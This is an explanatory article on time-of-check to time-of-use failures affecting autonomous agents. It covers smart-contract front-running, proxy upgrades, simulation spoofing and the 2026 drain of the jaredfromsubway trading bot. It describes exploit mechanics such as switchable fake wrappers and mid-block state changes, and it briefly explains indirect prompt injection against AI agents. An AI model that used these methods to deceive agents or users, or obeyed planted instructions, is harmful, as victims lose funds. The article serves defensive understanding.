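# Agents acting on stale assumptions when counterparties can change the rules

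## What does it mean to act on a check that no longer holds?

An autonomous agent is a program, such as a simple trading bot or an AI model with tools, that chooses and carries out actions for someone without approval of each one. Its counterparties are the things it deals with but does not control (a program on a blockchain, a token, a website, a software tool, a trading venue) and whoever can change them. An agent usually checks something, such as a price or a permission, before acting. The action takes effect after a gap that may last milliseconds or months. If the counterparty changes in that gap, the agent may act on a fact that is no longer true. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) failure. They have known about it in operating systems since the 1970s, and it also occurs in decentralised finance (DeFi), which is trading, lending and saving through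 programs on a blockchain.

### The puzzle contract

Luu, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Making Smart Contracts Smarter*, describe a smart contract that pays a reward to whoever solves a computational puzzle. A smart contract is a program at a blockchain address that holds assets and runs when someone calls it. *Exploiting The Laws of Order in Smart Contracts* (2018) describes such a contract as a package of code and changeable data. In the puzzle contract, that data includes the size of the reward. Anyone may submit an answer, but only the owner, who created the contract, may reset the reward. When the owner does so, the contract returns the old sum to the owner and holds the new one instead.

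To submit an answer, the solver sends a transaction, which is a signed request to the blockchain network. The request waits in public view and takes effect only after a miner (on Ethereum today, a validator) includes it in a block, which is a batch of transactions. In 2016, this took about 12 seconds on Ethereum. Every computer on the network then runs the block's transactions in the order the miner chose.

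Suppose the solver reads that the reward is 100 coins and submits the answer. The owner, watching the network, sees the pending answer and sends a transaction that cuts the reward to almost nothing. If the miner puts the owner's transaction first, the contract accepts the correct answer and the owner gets it for almost nothing. The owner's transaction may not go first, but Luu and colleagues point out that a higher fee, or an arrangement with miners, improves the odds.

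Nobody changed the contract's code, but the solver had based its decision on a stored number, which the owner could change at will. Luu and colleagues describe smart contracts as immutable, and for a contract like this one that is true only of the code (a later section covers proxies, which get around this).

The same team built an analysis tool and ran it on 19,366 Ethereum contracts. It flagged 3,056 (15.7%) as having this weakness, meaning that the order of transactions could change who received money. Most of these were copies, and only 135 were distinct programs. The team found source code for 32, read it, and confirmed 23 while rejecting 9 as false alarms. The 15.7% is therefore a rough estimate of how many contracts were vulnerable, and it doesn't measure how often anyone exploited them.

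A careful solver might have first run a simulation, which tries a transaction on a copy of the current blockchain state. Some wallets offer this so that users can preview the result. Here it would have correctly shown 100 coins, because the reward had not yet changed, but the reward could still change before the real transaction ran. In *WalletProbe*, Hu, He and Wang (2025) tested 39 browser extensions that serve as cryptocurrency wallets or transaction checkers. Ten of them offered simulation, and all ten could mislead a user in this way. Hu and colleagues regard the limit as inherent, because the simulator runs one transaction by itself and cannot account for another that enters the block ahead of it.

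The gap can also be much longer than 12 seconds. A user who gives an approval grants another contract an allowance, which is standing permission to take up to a set amount of a token from the user's account. The user checks the contract when giving the approval, but the contract can draw on the allowance at any time until the user withdraws it. Hu and colleagues counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025, which they take as a sign of widespread potential for abuse. The count measures exposure, though, and many of those approvals presumably went to contracts that never misused them.

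An admin key is the signing key, or group of keys, that can replace a contract's code or change its settings. The puzzle owner's power to change the reward is about the simplest example. A timelock is an enforced delay between publicly announcing a change and applying it. Even a one-hour timelock on the reward would have prevented the owner from announcing a cut and applying it while an answer was waiting. The solver would still have needed to check for cuts already announced.

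### From operating systems to agents

The term "time-of-check to time-of-use" is older than the file-system examples that usually illustrate it. It appears in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), a report for the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). In the report's example, a user asks the operating system to read data into the user's own memory. The system checks that the location is legitimate, then queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the user changes the location to one inside the operating system itself. When the device comes free, the system carries out the altered request and overwrites its own instructions with the user's. Forty years later, the solver's answer sat in a queue in much the same way, but the counterparty made the change.

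*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the version of this problem that most later work cites. A program with full privileges on a Unix system saves data to a file for an ordinary user. It first checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. Between the two steps, someone deletes the file and makes the name refer to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, although it checked the permissions of a different file.

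Bishop and Dilger call this a binding flaw, because the program wrongly assumes that a name stays bound to one object. A Unix program can refer to a file by path name or by file descriptor. The system looks up a path name afresh each time it is used, so anyone who can alter a directory along the path can change which file the name refers to. A file descriptor refers directly to the file, and no other process can repoint it. If two operations use the same descriptor, no one can switch the file between them.

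They require two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The *programming condition* is that an interval exists between two steps, with the second relying on what the first established. The *environmental condition* is that an untrusted person can upset what the first step established during that interval. For path names they make the second condition exact. Let w(I, x) be true if some untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. Then for a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

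w(I, d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) or … or w(I, dₙ) or w(I, f).

One untrustworthy link makes the whole path untrustworthy. Even if the path is sound, the object at the end may change. If the program is going to read a file, altering the file's contents is as effective as replacing the file with another.

Bishop and Dilger ran a prototype scanner on the mail program sendmail, and it reported 24 suspicious intervals. On inspection, only 5 met the programming condition, and an attacker could exploit those 5 only where the surrounding system gave the necessary access. One of the 5 was a previously unknown flaw that could expose other users' confidential files, and sendmail's next base distribution fixed it.

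In general, the failure requires a reference that someone can repoint, a gap between the check and the action, and a person or process able to make the change during that gap. In the puzzle contract, the reference is "the reward", which the contract looks up only when it runs. The gap is the wait for the next block, and the person is the owner. Bishop and Dilger's Unix analysis includes a file's owner among the people one has to trust. That assumption fits the puzzle contract poorly, because its owner has every legitimate right to set the reward and is also the one person who profits from cutting it during the wait.

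*Interaction-Aware Vulnerability Detection in Smart Contract Bytecodes* (2024) treats dependence on transaction order and TOCTOU as two names for the same vulnerability. The literature on AI agents is younger. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives TOCTOU its own category and puts two papers in it. One, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), locates the gap between an agent's successive actions, when the agent reads something in one step and relies on it in the next. The other studies agents that operate web browsers and contains the most useful formal statement of the problem.

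### The formal condition

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, write t_c for the time of the check and t_u for the time of use. The state of the counterparty at those two moments is s_c and s_u. For an action a and a state s, Bind(a, s) is the concrete thing or value that a refers to in s. A failure occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words, the state has changed between check and use, so the same action now refers to a different target or value. For the solver, the action a is "hand over this answer for the reward", Bind(a, s_c) is 100 coins, and Bind(a, s_u) is close to zero. For the Unix program, a is "open the file with this name", Bind(a, s_c) is the user's own file, and Bind(a, s_u) is the password file.

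The second half implies the first, since an action in a given state can have only one binding. The second half also matters more, because counterparties change all the time in ways that make no difference, and an agent that stopped at every change would get little done. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot (release it for use) after reading that the snapshot passed validation. The record's version number is 17. An audit update would move it to 18 and leave the snapshot as good as before. A failed validation would also move it to 18 but make promotion unsafe, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart from the version number alone. Zheng and colleagues used a real database to test a rule that blocked any action whose record had moved to a new version. In trials where the change was harmless,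 the rule stopped 80% of the actions.

Zheng and colleagues test whether the conditions that made the action safe still hold, while Jiang and colleagues test whether the action still refers to the same thing. The difference matters when money is involved. If the puzzle's owner *raises* the reward to 150 coins, the binding has changed, so Jiang and colleagues' formal condition counts a failure even though the solver has no reason to object. The opposite mismatch occurs in one of their own cases, where a one-time code expires before the agent submits it. The agent may enter the same code in the same box, so the binding is arguably unchanged, but the action no longer works.

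For an agent spending someone's money, the safety test seems the better guide because it allows for harmless or welcome changes, but it requires someone to write down beforehand what the decision depends on. The binding test requires less judgement but will sometimes stop an agent for no good reason.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of an atomic operation, meaning one in which nothing can happen between the check and the use. Web browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides what to do, and a language model may need several seconds to decide.

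### Ordinary change and hostile change

Neither test depends on motive. Lilienthal and Hong's definition allows the change to come from an adversary or from an unconnected process, and Luu and colleagues describe both a benign and a malicious version of the puzzle example. In the benign version, the owner updates the reward at about the same time as a solver sends an answer. Neither knows about the other, and the solver gets an unexpected sum. They consider the same accident more serious in marketplace contracts, where sellers often update prices and a buyer may pay much more than the price displayed when the order was sent. Jiang and colleagues give a web example with no adversary, in which an ordinary advertisement on the Forbes home page loads late and covers the spot where the agent was about to click.

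If an honest owner resets the reward once a day at a random moment, the chance that a reset falls within a given 12-second gap is 12 in 86,400, or 1 in 7,200. Halving the gap halves the risk. But if an owner waits for an answer to appear and then cuts the reward, the solver's own action triggers the change. An attempted cut is then close to certain, and the remaining uncertainty is whose transaction the miner runs first. A shorter gap helps against this owner only if it is too short for the owner to react.

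Ordinary changes may also help the agent. A price can move in its favour between the check and the action, and over many trades some of the losses and gains will cancel. But a counterparty who changes the terms because the agent has committed itself will only make them worse for the agent. An agent that estimates its risk from the past behaviour of honest counterparties will therefore underestimate the risk from a hostile one, probably by a lot. A single case may not show whether the change was hostile, because a cut that lands just before an answer looks the same on the blockchain whether or not the owner planned it.

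### False checks and planted instructions

Some counterparties deceive the agent during the check and change nothing afterwards. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) describes trapdoor tokens, whose code contains a hidden trap from the start. They target novice investors and trading bots that cannot understand the contract well. Honeypots target more expert victims. They seem to have a flaw that would let anyone drain them after first paying in, but the flaw is fake and the payment is lost. *The Art of The Scam* (2019) confirmed at least 282 honeypots after a scan of 151,935 contracts. Hu and colleagues also found 26 contracts with code that could behave differently in a wallet's simulation than on the live blockchain.

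In all these cases the agent was wrong about Bind(a, s_c) from the start. Checking again just before acting would give the same wrong answer, so only a better check would help. The boundary is less clear when a contract hides a power to change its terms. A bot might read a token's fee correctly but miss that the token's maker can raise it. If the maker raises the fee before the bot acts, that is a TOCTOU failure because the check was correct when the bot made it, but a better check would have revealed the risk.

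AI agents face a separate danger from instructions planted in material they read, such as a web page or an email. BCS's *What is indirect prompt injection and does it work* explains that most AI models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, so a model may obey text it was only supposed to process. In the notation above, planted instructions change a, the action the agent chooses, while a TOCTOU failure leaves a unchanged but changes what it refers to. Both Jiang and colleagues and Lilienthal and Hong exclude planted instructions from their studies for this or a similar reason. A hostile web page could use both methods on the same visitor, and an agent that never obeyed a planted instruction could still send its answer to the puzzle contract and collect almost nothing.

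## How can a contract change while its address stays the same?

The puzzle contract's owner could change one stored number. Many contracts give someone the larger power to change the rules themselves while users keep using the same address. Ethereum's developer guide, *Upgrading smart contracts*, explains that nobody can alter the program stored at an address, but a developer can arrange for different code to run when people use that address. An agent that reads one contract's code therefore learns that contract's instructions, but sometimes very little about what will happen to its money.

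### Proxies

A proxy is a contract that keeps a fixed address and its stored data but runs code from a second, replaceable contract, usually called the logic contract. *Proxy Hunting* (Bodell, Meisami and Duan, 2023) describes four parts of a proxy: the stored address of the current logic contract, a way to read that address, a way to replace it, and a catch-all function for requests the proxy cannot handle itself.

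In an auction built this way, a bidder sends a bid to the proxy's address. The proxy has no bidding function, so the catch-all handles the request by looking up the logic contract and running the bidding code there. A special instruction makes that code work on the proxy's own data and balance, so the bids and money stay with the proxy and the logic contract supplies only code. To upgrade the auction, the developer publishes a new logic contract and replaces the address stored in the proxy with the new one. The next bid goes to the same proxy address but runs the new code. Bidders do not have to do anything and may not know that the code has changed.

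In Bishop and Dilger's terms, the proxy's address behaves like a path name, because the system looks up where it leads each time. The upgrade doesn't change the proxy's own code, so an agent that compared that code with a saved copy would find no difference unless it also read the address stored in the proxy and compared the code there.

*UPC Sentinel* (2025) sorts eight kinds of proxy by where they keep the logic contract's address and the function that changes that address. Six keep both in the proxy or the logic contract. The other two, beacon and registry proxies, get the address from an outside contract. A single change to a beacon upgrades every proxy that uses it, without changing any proxy's own code or stored data. A diamond proxy, one of the six, can use a different logic contract for each function, so an admin could replace the code for withdrawals and leave the code for deposits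 unchanged.

New code also inherits old data and may misread it. Bodell and colleagues describe a marketplace whose new logic contract kept an on/off switch for sales in the same storage space as the proxy's record of its owner. When the owner closed sales, the contract overwrote part of the owner's address. Only the owner could upgrade the contract, so nobody could upgrade it after that.

Whoever holds the admin key can upgrade the contract, although some projects leave the decision to a vote of their token holders.

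An upgrade takes a transaction, and the blockchain keeps every transaction, so in principle anyone can look it up afterwards, but finding the right one is harder. Many proxies also write an event, a labelled entry in the blockchain's log, but developers choose different labels. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, examined a random sample of 5,000 upgradeable proxies and settled on nine kinds of event that record upgrades. A search for those nine will miss a contract that uses another label or writes no event.

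Most people instead rely on a blockchain explorer, a website that shows contracts and their code. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, found that the main explorers for Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain failed to recognise 64,273 of 83,085 upgraded contracts, or 77%. For 319 contracts on Ethereum, the explorer showed different code from the code that ran. One of these contracts stored one address where explorers look and the address it actually used elsewhere. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to deceive users, although a comment in the contract's code gives a harmless reason (the developer wanted the explorer to pick up the contract's list of functions). An agent that gets a contract's code from an explorer may therefore start with the wrong code, even if the contract never changes afterwards.

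### Settings

Even without a proxy, a contract can store values that an admin may change, such as a fee, a withdrawal limit or its price source. The instruction "deduct the current fee" is the same whether the fee is 1% or 90%, so an agent can't detect the change by comparing code. The change does appear in the stored value, and a transaction records who made it.

The admin can change a setting only within the limits the code sets. If the code caps the fee at 2% and nobody can upgrade the contract, an agent can read the cap once and rely on it, though it would have to read the fee itself again each time. Without a cap, changing a setting can cost a user as much as changing the code. It also takes less work, because the admin doesn't have to write a new program, and it may look routine.

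### Outside contracts

Contracts often call other contracts. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes a main contract that holds the core rules and calls "satellite" contracts for particular tasks. The main contract stores the satellites' addresses, and its admin can switch to a different satellite. That switch at least changes a stored address in the contract the agent checked.

A contract's behavior can also change when only a contract it depends on changes. Suppose an agent has read all the code of a lending contract and borrows through it. The lending contract has no admin and no adjustable settings, but it takes its prices from a second contract, which is a proxy. The second contract's admin then upgrades it, and the new code values the agent's collateral at half the old figure. The agent might lose its collateral, even though comparing the lending contract's code and stored data before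 and after the upgrade would show no difference.

Bishop and Dilger's rule that one untrustworthy link makes a whole file path untrustworthy also applies to a chain of contract calls. The untrusted person who can change a contract in the chain may be a stranger to the agent's counterparty, whose developers could be as surprised by the change as the agent. To rule this out, the agent would have to list every contract that its action calls, directly or indirectly, and find out who can change each one. Even then, the list would be accurate only until someone changed one of those contracts.

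### Deleting a contract and replacing it

Proxies, settings and outside contracts all leave the code at the checked address unchanged, but a rarer method replaced it. Ethereum had a self-destruct instruction that wiped a contract's code and data, and in 2019 it gained an instruction for creating a contract at an address that the developer could fix in advance. Using both, a developer could delete a contract and put different code at the same address. People called these contracts metamorphic. Bodell and colleagues cite a count by Michael Fröwis and Rainer Böhme, who found that 41 of 32 million contracts had changed code in this way. In 2023 an attacker used this method to gain control of the governance of Tornado Cash, a service for private payments, by replacing the code of a proposal that voters had already approved.

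Ethereum restricted self-destruction in March 2024 through Ethereum Improvement Proposal 6780 (EIP-6780). A contract that self-destructs now sends its coins away but keeps its code and data, unless it self-destructs in the transaction that created it. The technical note *EIP-6780 restricts SELFDESTRUCT to same-transaction contracts eliminating metamorphic contract patterns* calls the end of metamorphic contracts the main security consequence.

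According to the discussion thread for *EIP-6780*, its main purpose is to prepare for a new way of storing Ethereum's data, under which the network could not easily find everything a deleted contract had stored. The proposal makes an exception for contracts created in the same transaction because their data is still in memory. One objection in the thread was that developers had never meant metamorphic contracts to be final, and that making their code permanent could freeze the assets inside. *EIP-4760*, an alternative plan for disabling the deletion instruction, lists re-creation at the same address as the only use that would break.

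The restriction on self-destruction does not stop changes made through proxies, settings or outside contracts, because none of them needs self-destruction. The exception for contracts created and destroyed within one transaction also remains. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026), a proposal still under review, would preserve any coins left in such a contract but still clear its code. The exception probably matters little to an agent that checks first and acts later, because the code is not there to read beforehand and an empty address should itself be a warning.

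The rules differ on other blockchains. TRON announced the same restriction only in March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *SELFDESTRUCT Flash News List*. Solana allows code to be replaced by design, and each program's account records an upgrade authority, as the security firm Neodyme explains. An agent that works across several chains therefore cannot assume that Ethereum's rules apply to the others.

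### What a comparison of code would reveal

| Route | What changes | What looks unchanged | Who can do it | Public trace | Would comparing code before and after reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy upgrade | The stored address of the logic contract | The proxy's address, code and balance | Holder of the admin key, or a vote | A transaction and a new stored address; often an event | Not at the proxy; yes if the agent also compares the logic contract |
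| Beacon or registry upgrade | The address held by the beacon or registry | The proxy's address, code and stored data | Whoever controls the beacon or registry | A transaction there, and none at the proxy | Only if the agent follows the trail through to the logic contract |
| New setting | A fee, limit or price source | All the code | The admin, within any limits in the code | A transaction and a new stored value; sometimes an event | No |
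| Switch to another outside contract | The stored address of the outside contract | The main contract's code | The main contract's admin | A transaction and a new stored address at the main contract | Not at the main contract; usually yes if the agent compares the outside contracts too |
| Change inside an outside contract | That contract's code or settings | The checked contract's code and stored data | The outside contract's admin | A transaction at the outside contract only | Not at the checked contract; elsewhere only if code changed, and not if a setting did |
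| Deletion and replacement (Ethereum before March 2024) | The code at the address itself | The address | Whoever could trigger the deletion and re-create the contract | A deletion and a later creation | Yes |

An agent that compares the code at an address over time detects only replacement of that code, which was always rare and which Ethereum has since blocked. If it also follows the addresses stored in the contract, it detects proxy upgrades and switched contracts. Neither check detects changed settings, so the agent also has to read the values that its decision depends on.

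### How common are upgradeable contracts?

Published figures run from 1% of contracts to 54%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

Bodell and colleagues studied 861,657 contracts whose developers had published the source code, deployed on eight blockchains from 2017 to 2022. They identified 8,815 upgradeable proxies, or 1.02%. The share was 1.11% on Ethereum, 0.58% on Binance Smart Chain and 6.25% on Optimism, where the sample was only 960 contracts. The upgradeable proxies held more than $3 billion at prices on 30 September 2022.

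*Proxion* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 80% of Ethereum contracts are available only in compiled form, so its tool runs the compiled code with test inputs and checks whether the contract passes the request on to another contract. Of the 36 million contracts live on Ethereum at the end of October 2023, the tool classed 54.2%, about 19.6 million, as proxies.

About 89% of those proxies are clones with the logic contract's address written permanently into their code, so nobody can point them at a different contract. The remaining 2.1 million or so, about 6% of live contracts, keep the address in storage, where it can be changed if someone has the power to replace it. Not all of them necessarily give anyone that power, so 6% is an upper estimate of the share that can change this way. Chen and colleagues found that 51,925 proxies had changed their logic contract at least once.

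Qasse and colleagues searched 44 million Ethereum contracts for known proxy designs and estimated that 3% were upgradeable proxies. They found that only 0.34% of those proxies had been upgraded, which works out to roughly 4,500 contracts. This is less than a tenth of Chen and colleagues' count, probably because Qasse and colleagues traced upgrades through the nine event labels and left out contracts without published source code, while Chen and colleagues read the stored addresses directly.

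Wang and colleagues made the largest count of actual upgrades. They searched the first 18 million blocks of Ethereum (to August 2023) and the first 32 million of Binance Smart Chain for contracts that had run code borrowed from more than one other contract. They found 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which 83,085 (10%) had changed the code they ran. The 10% is not comparable with the 0.34%, because they excluded contracts that had only ever used one logic contract before they began counting. Only 30% of the upgraded contracts followed the two published proxy standards they checked for, so a tool that looks only for those standards would miss most of these contracts.

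Many upgraded contracts also change together. On Ethereum, 65,196 of them shared 7,123 distinct upgrade histories. Wang and colleagues cite wallet providers, whose users may each have a separate contract that runs shared code. One decision can therefore change the terms for thousands of addresses.

For an agent, the 1% from Bodell and colleagues probably understates its exposure to changeable contracts. The figure leaves out contracts with changeable settings and fixed contracts that depend on changeable ones. It also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a busy exchange, though an agent will mostly deal with the exchange. The low rate of past upgrades is only mildly reassuring, because an admin who has never upgraded a contract can still do so.

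### Is upgradeability a bug?

ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), by the security engineer Steve Marx, argues that smart contracts are useful because nobody can change their code, which lets people deal with each other without trust. On this view, upgradeability is a defect because it removes that assurance, although developers can limit the damage.

Marx's example is a stranger who offers to pay back 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) tomorrow for 1 ether today. The offer is worthless if it rests on a bare promise. But suppose the stranger puts 1 ether into a contract whose fixed code lets the investor add another and withdraw both after 24 hours. Anyone who can read the code can accept safely. If the same code is behind a proxy, the stranger has 24 hours to swap it for a version that pays only the stranger. An immediate payout would not solve the problem, because the stranger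 could try to upgrade the contract before the investor's transaction goes through. This is the same race as in the puzzle contract, except that the owner can now replace the whole program.

The argument works well for that contract because its outcome depends only on its own balance and the time. A lending contract depends on outside prices, and fixed code cannot guarantee what the price source will report. Fixed code is necessary for the assurance Marx wants, but it is not enough for much of DeFi.

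The usual reply is that nobody can repair a contract that can't be changed. Bodell and colleagues point out that developers can take ordinary software offline to fix it, whereas a contract keeps running on a network that no one can shut down for maintenance. A flaw in code that can't be changed stays there for anyone to find. Marx prefers migration, in which the developer publishes a new contract and users choose whether to move to it. But *Upgrading smart contracts* notes that copying balances across is slow and expensive, and that other contracts must update the address they use. Anyone who doesn't notice the change keeps using the flawed contract.

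Qasse and colleagues found that developers upgrade contracts mainly to improve features or fix vulnerabilities, although a significant share of upgrades fit neither description. New code can also introduce new flaws, so an agent should not assume that an upgrade is an improvement. Trail of Bits' *Differential fuzz testing upgradeable smart contracts with Diffusc* (2023) gives the example of SafeMoon, a token whose upgrade introduced a simple error. An attacker used the error to take about $8.9 million from a trading pool in March 2023.

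Marx also offers compromises for developers who insist on upgrades. In his example, the owner could announce any change 48 hours ahead, which leaves time to withdraw because the contract locks funds for only 24 hours. The contract could also restrict a setting to move in one direction, so that the owner might triple the investor's money but never reduce the payout. Or users could stay on the old code until they choose to switch.

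The delay does harm when an upgrade is faulty, because it also applies to the fix. In September 2021 the lending service Compound released an upgrade with an error. Its rules required seven days' notice before the next change, so the developers could see the error but couldn't correct it right away. Bodell and colleagues put the loss at $100 million in tokens. They recommend that developers include an emergency upgrade or a way to pause the contract. Either would have helped Compound, but would also restore someone's power to change the terms without notice.

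## What happened when a counterparty changed its behaviour within seconds of the check?

Compound's developers had to wait seven days to correct their contract, but the people behind two thefts, in January 2025 and June 2026, had built contracts whose behaviour they could change at any moment. The first victim was a person relying on a wallet's preview, and the second was one of the busiest trading bots on Ethereum.

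### The theft of 143.45 ETH

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes the theft of 143.45 ether (ETH), then worth $460,895. Scam Sniffer makes a browser extension against such scams. The victim visited a phishing site that offered free ether. SC Media reports that such sites imitate legitimate platforms. The victim's wallet simulated the claim and showed that it would bring in a tiny amount of ETH. The site's operators then changed the data stored in the contract that would handle the claim. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet. Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* reported the attack on 10 January 2025.

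The victim's action was to make a claim (a in the notation of Jiang and colleagues). At the time of the check, the claim would have sent the victim a tiny payment (Bind(a, s_c)), but when it ran, it emptied the wallet (Bind(a, s_u)).

The January victim's wallet accurately reported what the contract would have done at the time of the check. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* describes an older problem, in which simulators used placeholder values for some facts about the current block. A malicious contract could detect the placeholders and appear harmless only in simulation. In Zengo's demonstration, the preview showed a return of about $30 for 10 cents, but the real transaction paid nothing. Most wallet makers quickly fixed this by supplying realistic values, but that fix would not have helped the January victim.

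A more recent simulation probably would have helped. Thirty seconds is two or three Ethereum blocks, and the change was already on the blockchain when the victim signed. Scam Sniffer advises wallets to refresh their simulations at a rate that suits the blockchain's block time, force a refresh before any critical operation, show how old a result is, and warn the user when it is too old.

An agent could follow this advice more easily than a person, since it can simulate a transaction and sign it within a fraction of a second. That would remove the 30-second gap these thieves used, but a thief could still make the change while the signed transaction was waiting to be included in a block, as the puzzle owner did.

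Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, ran 50 scripted scenarios in which the counterparty changed its behaviour just after the check, and a guard that relied on simulation missed all 50. The script always made the change in time, so the result doesn't show how often a real attacker would manage to. *What are transaction simulations?*, a help page from the wallet maker MetaMask, describes a newer version of simulation that cancels the transaction if the result differs from the preview (covered in a later section).

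It is unclear how common this kind of theft is. Scam Sniffer's report on 2025 counts 106,106 victims of wallet-draining phishing sites, with total losses of $83.85 million, 83% less than in 2024. It lists eleven thefts of at least $1 million and labels none of them as simulation spoofing. But the list sorts thefts by the type of transaction or permission the victim signed, so it would have no category for misleading previews, and the January theft was too small to be included.

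### How the trading bot made its money

The bot known as jaredfromsubway had been trading on Ethereum since early 2023. It made money from maximal extractable value (MEV), which EBA and ESMA (2025), the European Union's banking and securities regulators, define as the most that a validator or anyone else can make by changing the order of transactions. No person approved its trades. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a security company's account of the June theft, explains that such a bot finds an opportunity, signs the trade and submits it in one automated loop, because its only advantage is speed.

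The bot was best known for sandwich trades. Suppose a token costs $1.00, and a trader sends an order large enough to push the price to $1.02. The bot detects the pending order and buys first, which raises the price to $1.01. The trader's order then goes through at the higher price and pushes it to about $1.03, and the bot immediately sells. The price the trader saw when placing the order was stale by the time the order went through, so the trader pays more than that price and the bot keeps some of the difference.

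Blockaid estimates that jaredfromsubway carried out 70% of sandwich trades on Ethereum. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Jaredfromsubway MEV bot drained after approving its own $7.5M theft* cites reports that such trades cost other traders about $60 million a year. The bot would use very large sums to pursue very small gains. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it committed more than $1.14 million to get ahead of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's trade, which was worth a few dollars.

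The bot also did arbitrage, buying a token where its price was low and selling it where the price was higher, and the attacker used this activity. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), a review of the week's thefts by another security company, points out that an arbitrage bot has to deal with whatever new tokens and pools appear. A pool is a contract that holds two tokens and lets people swap one for the other. In most of its trades, the bot sent tokens straight to a pool, which requires no allowance.

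Some trades, however, went through a wrapper, a contract that takes a deposit of one token and issues a substitute the holder can later exchange back. A wrapper collects the deposit itself, so the bot first had to grant it an allowance for the amount of the trade.

### How the attacker emptied the bot

The attacker built fake wrappers for three real tokens: wrapped ether (WETH), which is ether in token form, and the dollar-backed coins USDC and USDT. The attacker also set up pools for trading the fake wrappers, with prices that made a round trip look profitable.

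*JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, by CertiK, a third security company, follows part of the bot's first trade. The bot granted an allowance of about 0.0074 WETH. The wrapper took the full amount, leaving no allowance, as an honest wrapper would have. The bot ended the round trip with about 0.0086 WETH, a gain of roughly $2.

The attacker left this arrangement alone for nearly a day, then began using a switch that changed how the wrappers behaved for one block at a time. When the switch was on, a wrapper didn't collect the deposit but completed the rest of the trade and paid the bot a small sum, so the full allowance stayed open. The attacker turned the switch on in the same block as the bot's trade, so the change came within seconds of the bot's decision. The switch was in an outside contract, which the previous section described as one of the harder places to notice a change. Anyone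 who tested a wrapper while the switch was off would have found it collecting deposits normally.

Meanwhile the trades grew. Blockaid counted 423 approvals in 42 transactions, for amounts that rose from about 0.007 WETH to 0.6, 8.6, 10.1 and finally 92.16. The early trades used up some of these approvals. At 18:49 UTC on 20 June 2026, about six blocks after the last of the large trades, the attacker sent a single transaction that drew on all the allowances still open. It took 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and about 2.04 million USDT. The bot did not have to do anything for this transaction to succeed, because it had already given every permission the attacker needed.

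| Time before the final transaction | What the fake wrapper did | Effect on the bot's balance | Allowance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 21 hours to about 1 hour | Took the deposit and later returned slightly more | Small gain | None |
| The last hour, when the switch was on | Took no deposit and paid a small sum | Small gain | The full amount |
| The final transaction | Took the bot's tokens, up to the open allowance | Loss of about $7.5 million in total | Little or none |

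Each allowance covered one trade, which would normally be a sensible limit, unlike the many unlimited approvals that Hu and colleagues counted. The Block cites a report by the pseudonymous developer banteg, who found 16 open allowances of about 92.16 WETH each, which together account for all the WETH that the attacker took.

### Where the accounts disagree

The blockchain record supports a loss of about $7.5 million. An X account using the bot's name claimed $15 million and offered a $1 million bounty for the money's return, but several analysts called the account an impersonator. The Block found that the account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promotional posts. The Block also reports that no security firm has traced a loss larger than about $7.5 million. BlockSec gives $15 million in its summary, but it traced only $7.5 million itself and took the rest from the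 disputed claim.

Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* calls the $15 million figure erroneous and reports what seems to be the real operator's response, a message sent from the bot's own blockchain account asking the attacker to return 2,150 ETH within 48 hours. The attacker had converted the stolen tokens into about 4,427 ETH, so this was roughly half. If the loss had been $15 million, the operator would have been asking for only about a quarter of it, which seems less likely as an opening offer. Blockaid says nobody recovered any of the money.

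Reports also give different but compatible counts of the fake token contracts. CertiK reports that the attacker deployed 131 and used 66 of them in the final transaction, and that 60 of those 66 held an allowance from the bot. Blockaid and The Block mention only the 66.

The accounts of how long the attack took are harder to reconcile. CryptoSlate and The Block, both citing Blockaid, describe several weeks of work. CertiK's block numbers put the bot's first trade 6,271 blocks before the final transaction, or about 21 hours at 12 seconds a block. BlockSec says the attacker built the trap in about 19 minutes at the start of that period. The attacker may well have spent weeks writing the contracts and testing them privately, but The Block's statement that the attacker deployed them over several weeks does not fit this timeline.

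Estimates of when the last stage began and how long it lasted also differ. CertiK's block numbers put the first use of the switch about 54 minutes before the end, and BlockSec's put the first unused allowance about 35 minutes before. BlockSec also says this stage lasted about 600 blocks, or two hours, which conflicts with its own starting point. Protos cites a figure of 97 blocks, or about 19 minutes, from banteg's report, which may cover only part of the sequence. By any of these estimates, trading was normal for most of the time the trap was running, and the dangerous allowances built up quickly at the end.

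### The assumption that went stale

The bot assumed that a trade would use up the allowance. That had been true in the early trades, but the bot did not check whether it was still true after the later ones. It seems to have judged trades by their profit, which was small and positive whether or not the allowance was used. In a normal trade of the largest size, 92.16 WETH left the bot and slightly more came back. When the switch was on, nothing went out and a small sum came in.

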